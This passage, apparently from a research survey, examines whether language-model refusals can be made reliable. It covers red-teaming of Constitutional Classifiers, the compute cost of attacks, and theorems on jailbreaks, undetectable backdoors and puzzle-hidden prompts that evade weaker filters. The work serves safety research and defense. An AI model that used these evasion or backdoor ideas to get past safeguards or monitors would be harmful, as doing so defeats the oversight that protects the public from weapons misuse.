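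A fixed set of attacks is also a weak test because developers can train against it or adjust their defenses until the attacks fail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers typically develop new attacks to get around defenses that used to work. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a filter Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That result is useful for the technique tested, but it sets no limit on the success of techniques that attackers develop in response.

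An early experiment with language models showed that random and adaptive tests can give quite different results for the same training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would continue a story without injuring any characters. One model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if it seemed to describe an injury. The researchers trained the classifier on failures that contractors found by hand, automatic paraphrases of those failures, and further failures that contractors found with a tool that suggested promising word changes.

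| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test, for which contractors labeled 100,033 passages, showed no improvement. Two misses among 2,447 injuries are compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.26%, so a test this size could easily fail to detect a halving of the rate. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that random sampling is a very expensive way to compare highly reliable classifiers. However, contractors took roughly twice as long to find failures.

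The final classifier was also robust to examples that contractors had written to fool its predecessors. But contractors with the tool still found a new failure every 26 minutes on average, so a developer who tested the classifier only on the old examples would have thought it much safer than it was. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant, but when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found worse ones than the contractors had.

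If skilled people search adaptively and find no failures, that is stronger evidence than finding none with old attacks. But it shows only that particular people with particular tools did not find a failure in the time they had, and no formula converts that into a failure rate for other attackers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The largest published exercises of this kind tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that monitor a conversation and block harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the filters are trained. A language model generates training examples from a "constitution," a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and the researchers add automatically generated attacks, so the training is partly adversarial.

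They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six at full detail. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but had exploited a software error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged its answer.

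The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. With this version's filters, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without the filters. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and the researchers tested the practical version only with automated evaluations.

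Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four later systems using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
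|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which also uses the protected model's activations to detect harmful content. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, whereas four attacks on the earlier design had.

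These are strong results for a deployed safeguard, but the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. One failure in 198,000 independent attempts would give an upper limit of 24 per million, which is above the measured rate for the earlier design. If the final system had been no better than that design, participants would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, because people build on what they have learned. The questions and rewards changed between some tests as well.

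A clean red-teaming result does not establish a worst-case limit. The clearest evidence is in a footnote about the third system, which has two filters in sequence. Nobody in the reward program found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is about an eighth of the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but a service that handles 100 million queries a day would still refuse 50,000 of them, most presumably harmless.

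### What an attack costs

Since enough attempts will break most systems, some researchers measure how much computing power a successful attack takes instead of how often attacks succeed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognizing spam. Attack success rose smoothly as they gave the attack more computing power, both before and after adversarial training. Larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had received safety training. In one case, the larger of two models had over 50 times as many parameters but was easier to attack.

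The researchers then asked how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more for adversarial training. They plotted the two amounts on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker must double its own. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 16 times as much computing power forces the attacker to use only four times as much.

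A slope below 1 means that the balance shifts toward the attacker as both sides use more computing power, but it doesn't determine which side needs more at the start. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to become robust, and their curves were more favorable to the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models could eventually give defenders the advantage if this trend continues, but that extrapolates a long way from small models and simple tasks.

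*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) extends this approach to chat models and harmful requests by plotting risk against the computing power an attacker uses. It also finds that the benefits of larger models differ between types of attack.

Costs in dollars are easier to compare across companies. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. That result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, but it shows that safeguards in use at the same time can differ greatly.

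### Deciding whether to release a model

A developer still has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a company expects a million serious attempts at misuse and will tolerate one success on average. It needs a failure rate of at most one in a million, and establishing that takes about three million independent tests with no failures. If a more capable model would make each success ten times as harmful, the acceptable rate falls to one in ten million. A filter that was good enough for the old model could then be inadequate for the new one, even with the same test results.

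Anthropic gave a similar reason for delaying releases in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that developers can make the risks of AI very small but never zero. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which Amodei said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

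Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This access may help evaluators find failures that paid volunteers miss, as the outside experts did with Anthropic's two-filter system, but their search still can't prove that no failures remain.

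## Do impossibility theorems rule out reliable refusal?

Red-teaming can't prove that a model has no failing prompts. Several papers present theorems meant to show that some failing prompts must remain however well the developer trains the model. These theorems help locate the weak points of refusal, but none shows that every useful model has a jailbreak an attacker can find with little effort.

### Bringing out a harmful component

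Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The main theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be greater than zero. The average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And P₋ must stay distinguishable from P₊, which means that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises log[P₋(s)/P₊(s)], the logarithm of the evidence ratio for the prompt s, by more than β on average. Then some prompt with a length of

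(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After the prompt s, the weight of the bad component is

αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)].

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

| Sentences in the prompt | Evidence ratio | Weight of the bad component |
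|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 million | 50% |
| 4 | 100 million | 99% |

Reducing α helps little because the required prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need 1.5 more sentences. Text that favors P₊, such as a developer's standing instructions or the model's own earlier refusals, lowers the weight again, and in this example one such sentence could cancel one of the attacker's. Wolf and colleagues prove that a longer prompt can still overcome such text. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the required length.

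They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using agreeableness and opposition to immigration as the behaviors, not requests for dangerous instructions. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted. They estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before safety training. To make up for that, training would have to reduce α to its fifth power, for example from one in 100 to one in 10 billion. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out.

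### Does the component survive training?

Models that refuse harmful requests usually still assign some probability to harmful answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes et al., 2026) studied four open models that gave no harmful answers to 100 direct requests when they always chose the most likely next token. It then followed many of the other likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those a judge considered harmful. The totals ranged from 0.4% to 21%. The method ignores unlikely continuations, so the true totals can only be higher, apart from errors by the judge.

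The theorem requires a persistently bad component, although the abstract of Wolf and colleagues suggests that a positive probability of harmful answers is enough. A model that writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a million each time, regardless of what came before, has no such component, and no prompt can raise that probability. If harmful sentences score −1 and all others +1, a component with a negative average score must write harmful sentences more than half the time, so it would write ten in a row with a probability above 1/1,024. The model does so with probability 10^(−60), which limits the component's weight α to about 10^(−57). For twenty in a row the limit is about 10^(−114), and it keeps shrinking toward zero as the length grows, so no fixed positive α satisfies the limits for all lengths.

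The behavior of real models does depend heavily on context, but training may be able to weaken the dependence that matters here. A chat model receives markers that separate the user's text from its own, so it could learn that hostile text from a user is no evidence about how it should answer. The evidence ratio for each of the attacker's sentences would then be 1 instead of 100, and the weight of the bad component would stay at one in a million however long the prompt was. Some evidence suggests that training can move a model in this direction. For example, latent adversarial training stopped the many-shot attack in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues.

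Lowering β therefore looks more promising than lowering α. At β = 5, near the bottom of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated, α would have to be about 10^(−2,170) for the formula to require 1,000 sentences. If β were 0.05, an α of about 10^(−22) would be enough.

### A small safe region

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous activity, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. If a concept has n possible answers, the model's output is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. This list is a point on a simplex, which for three answers is a triangle with one answer at each corner. The point lies in the harmful zone if the harmful answers have total probability at least p.

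Su and colleagues make two main assumptions: that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, even if unlikely, and that an attacker can change the query to move the output a distance of up to ε toward the harmful zone.

With one safe answer, two harmful ones and a threshold p of 10%, the safe zone is a triangle at the safe corner of the simplex. Its sides are a tenth as long as those of the whole triangle, so it covers 1% of the area. If the attacker can raise the total probability of harmful answers by five percentage points, a model is secure only if that total starts below 5%, which is true in 0.25% of the area. With ten harmful answers and one safe one, the secure share is 0.05^10, or about 10^(−13), so a model placed at random on the simplex would almost certainly fail.

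The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the probability that the attacker succeeds against a model produced by a given training process. In simplified form, the bound is

1 − kv,

where v is the share of the simplex beyond the attacker's reach, and k is the highest density of trained models there, relative to an even spread. Harmful answers can have many wordings, so Su and colleagues expect v to be tiny and conclude that jailbreaks are unavoidable.

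But developers don't place models at random. If training put every model in the secure part of our triangle, the density there would be at least 1/0.25% = 400 times that of an even spread. Then kv would be at least 1 and the lower bound would be zero or negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out such training. A model can also be very safe even if harmful answers remain possible, for example with a total probability of 10^(−12).

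The theorem's assumption about the attacker already includes much of its conclusion. If harmful answers have a total probability of 6% and the threshold is 10%, assuming that the attacker can add five percentage points amounts to assuming that a successful query exists. The theorem only estimates how many models the attacker could push past the threshold. The robust risk limits how much the input can change, but ε here limits how much the output can change, and adversarial training tries to make that output change small.

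The paper's remedy also suggests room for improvement. Preference training normally penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, which can preserve harmful answers to harmful prompts. Su and colleagues instead compared the model's answer with the starting model's answer to a safer version of the prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0% with this change on one set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

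### Directions that escape refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the weakness inside the network. They treat a prompt's embeddings as a point that can move continuously, and ask whether a small move can make the model more likely to answer without changing its estimate of how harmful the request is.

Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates, and the model's perception of harm depended only on the first. If its tendency to answer has the gradient (3, 4), the part of the gradient that doesn't affect perceived harm, (0, 4), is a refusal-escape direction. Moving the embedding a distance of 0.1 in this direction raises the tendency to answer by about 0.4 and leaves perceived harm unchanged. Such a direction exists unless the tendency to answer depends, locally, only on perceived harm.

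Chen and colleagues prove that an escape direction is exactly the sum of contributions from five parts of the computation:

- the attention modules
- the feed-forward modules, which process each token position separately
- the normalization steps, which rescale activations
- the residual connections, which add each module's output to its input
- a terminal part, which is the mismatch at the last layer between the answer-or-refuse direction and the directions that carry perceived harm.

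The proof applies the chain rule backward through the network and, at each step, separates out the part of the gradient aligned with perceived harm.

The paper's impossibility theorem concerns removing these directions completely. It assumes that the relevant functions are real-analytic, which means, roughly, that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere around it. The contributions from normalization, residual connections and the terminal part then vanish either everywhere in the region or almost nowhere. If they don't vanish, the attention and feed-forward modules must cancel them near harmful prompts while still producing good answers to harmless ones. Under the theorem, no setting of the parameters can do both exactly unless the two tasks require the same function.

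The impossibility result depends on requiring the model to meet its targets exactly. For example, no polynomial can equal 0 for every x between 0 and 1 and equal 1 for every x between 2 and 3, because a polynomial that is 0 on an interval is 0 everywhere, but some polynomial comes within 0.001 of both targets on those intervals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking the escape directions may be enough in practice, and that they have not proved that real models meet the theorem's condition. Attackers can also only replace or add whole tokens, so an escape direction does not by itself give them a prompt.

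They tested the theory on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five kinds of jailbreak, collecting 100 pairs of a refused request and a successful jailbreak for each combination of model and jailbreak type. For each pair, they filled the gaps in the original request with blank embeddings, then moved in a straight line from it to the jailbreak. Almost all of the local shift toward answering lay along the escape direction, and the terminal part contributed most consistently.

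This finding is weaker than it sounds. The paper defines the direction of perceived harm using the original request without the blanks, so that direction has no component at the added positions. Any effect of the added tokens therefore counts as escape, and for a jailbreak that only adds tokens, the escape direction must account for 100% of the shift. A better test would measure perceived harm independently and check whether shrinking the escape directions makes jailbreaks less successful. The paper leaves both to future work.

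### Backdoors that no test can detect

Cryptography supports a different kind of limit, one on what anyone can compute in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly and obtain whatever output it wants.

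The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can create. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. An inspector who reads the network's code might still notice the signature check.

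The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random features, not language models. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and a variant assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve the corresponding problem.

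Undetectable backdoors limit what certification can do. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced robust classifiers, and a company could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. An efficient certifier that approved the honest classifiers would also have to approve the backdoored ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. But a backdoored classifier has a small, harmful change for every input, so those certificates would be false. An efficient certifier that never issues a false certificate must therefore reject nearly all the honest classifiers.

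Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it protects against small changes even if an opponent designed the network. The guarantee fails if the company can make changes much larger than the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) also shows that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its method provably removes every backdoor if the correct labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function, roughly one that a few wave-like patterns largely describe. Nobody has shown that correct refusals have this structure.

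*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their networks, scrambling them so that nobody can work out how they operate. The result doesn't cover a developer who releases ordinary weights.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that teaches a model to recognize triggers from labeled examples is also a way of learning the rule behind the triggers. A defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both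 worked for the attacker and resisted recovery. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help someone looking for a trigger that nobody has noticed.

### Filters weaker than the model

Many developers place a small filter that takes little compute to run in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this arrangement can fail. The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

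Suppose a puzzle takes 500 steps to solve, and the model can perform 1,000 steps but the filter only 10. The model can read a harmful request locked inside the puzzle, but the filter can't distinguish it from random data. In the proof, the puzzle is also disguised as an ordinary prompt, which is possible only if the innocent prompts are varied enough. The theorem is that for any collection of innocent prompts this varied, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

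The theorem proves only that some model is vulnerable. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. A model that solved the puzzle and then refused the request would be safe. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as when attackers stole over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

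This theorem doesn't apply to a filter as capable as the model, because such a filter can solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. But a developer may trust a capable model to judge prompts without trusting it to carry out every task. The theorem also covers only filters without full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers, which read the protected model's activations.

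Further theorems cover stronger filters but need stronger assumptions about the model. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter more powerful than the model fails, assuming one-way functions exist. The same is true if the model has a public key that the attacker can use, assuming public-key encryption exists. Another theorem shows that checking the model's answers can also fail, but only where the harm is hard to recognize. That might be the case for a complex business plan, but a filter can recognize an ordinary recipe for a weapon.

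Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that some models can have no accurate jailbreak classifier. They suppose that the most powerful model that attackers can jailbreak has a perfect classifier. Adding the classifier to the model would produce a better one, which they consider a contradiction. But attackers can't jailbreak the improved model, so the original is still the most powerful model that they can jailbreak, and there is no contradiction. The paper also argues that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one. Its experiment with three jailbreaks in Tamil gives little support for this claim, because GPT-4o judged one of its own three answers correctly, and so did a much weaker model.

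### What a failing prompt costs to find

The theorems differ in what they prove to exist and in what an attacker would have to do to find it.

| Work | What exists, under the assumptions | Cost of finding it | What a defender could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | A failing prompt, often short | Low for someone who can sample from the bad component or a close copy | How strongly a user's text shifts the model's behavior |
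| Su and colleagues | A failing query, for models within the attacker's reach | Not addressed | How far a new query can move the output |
| Chen and colleagues | A direction in the embeddings, not a prompt | Not addressed | The size of the direction |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | A failing input close to every input of a backdoored classifier | Low with the key, impractical without it | Who controls training, and whether to add noise |
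| Ball and colleagues | Hidden harmful prompts for a specially built model | Low | The filter's power and its access to the model |

Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing that an attacker can find a failing prompt with little effort. They prove that most sufficiently long samples from P₋ work, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a rare one. With their estimates for agreeableness, just over five sentences would give a 90% chance of success. But the attacker needs a good imitation of P₋. Wolf and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning the model under attack, and an attacker who can do that already has a badly behaved model and little need to jailbreak the original. The method would be more useful against a closed model if text from a different, open model worked equally well, which they did not test.

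With the signature-based backdoor, every input to the altered classifier has a failing input close to it, so the classifier's worst-case error is 100%. Yet if the original classifier was robust, nobody without the key can find a single failure in a reasonable time, even after seeing some of the key holder's examples. Proving that a model has failing prompts therefore doesn't by itself show that attackers can exploit them.

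No comparable proof covers the refusals of ordinary language models, and attackers regularly find jailbreaks. Developers can still make jailbreaks harder to find. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 attempts on average, and the developer closes an account after ten suspicious prompts. The attacker then needs about 1,000 accounts. If new training raises the average to a million attempts, the attacker needs about 100,000 accounts, even though a failing prompt still exists. None of these theorems limits how difficult a developer can make this search. If the model's weights are downloadable, however, the developer can't close accounts or count attempts, so the difficulty depends on the model alone.
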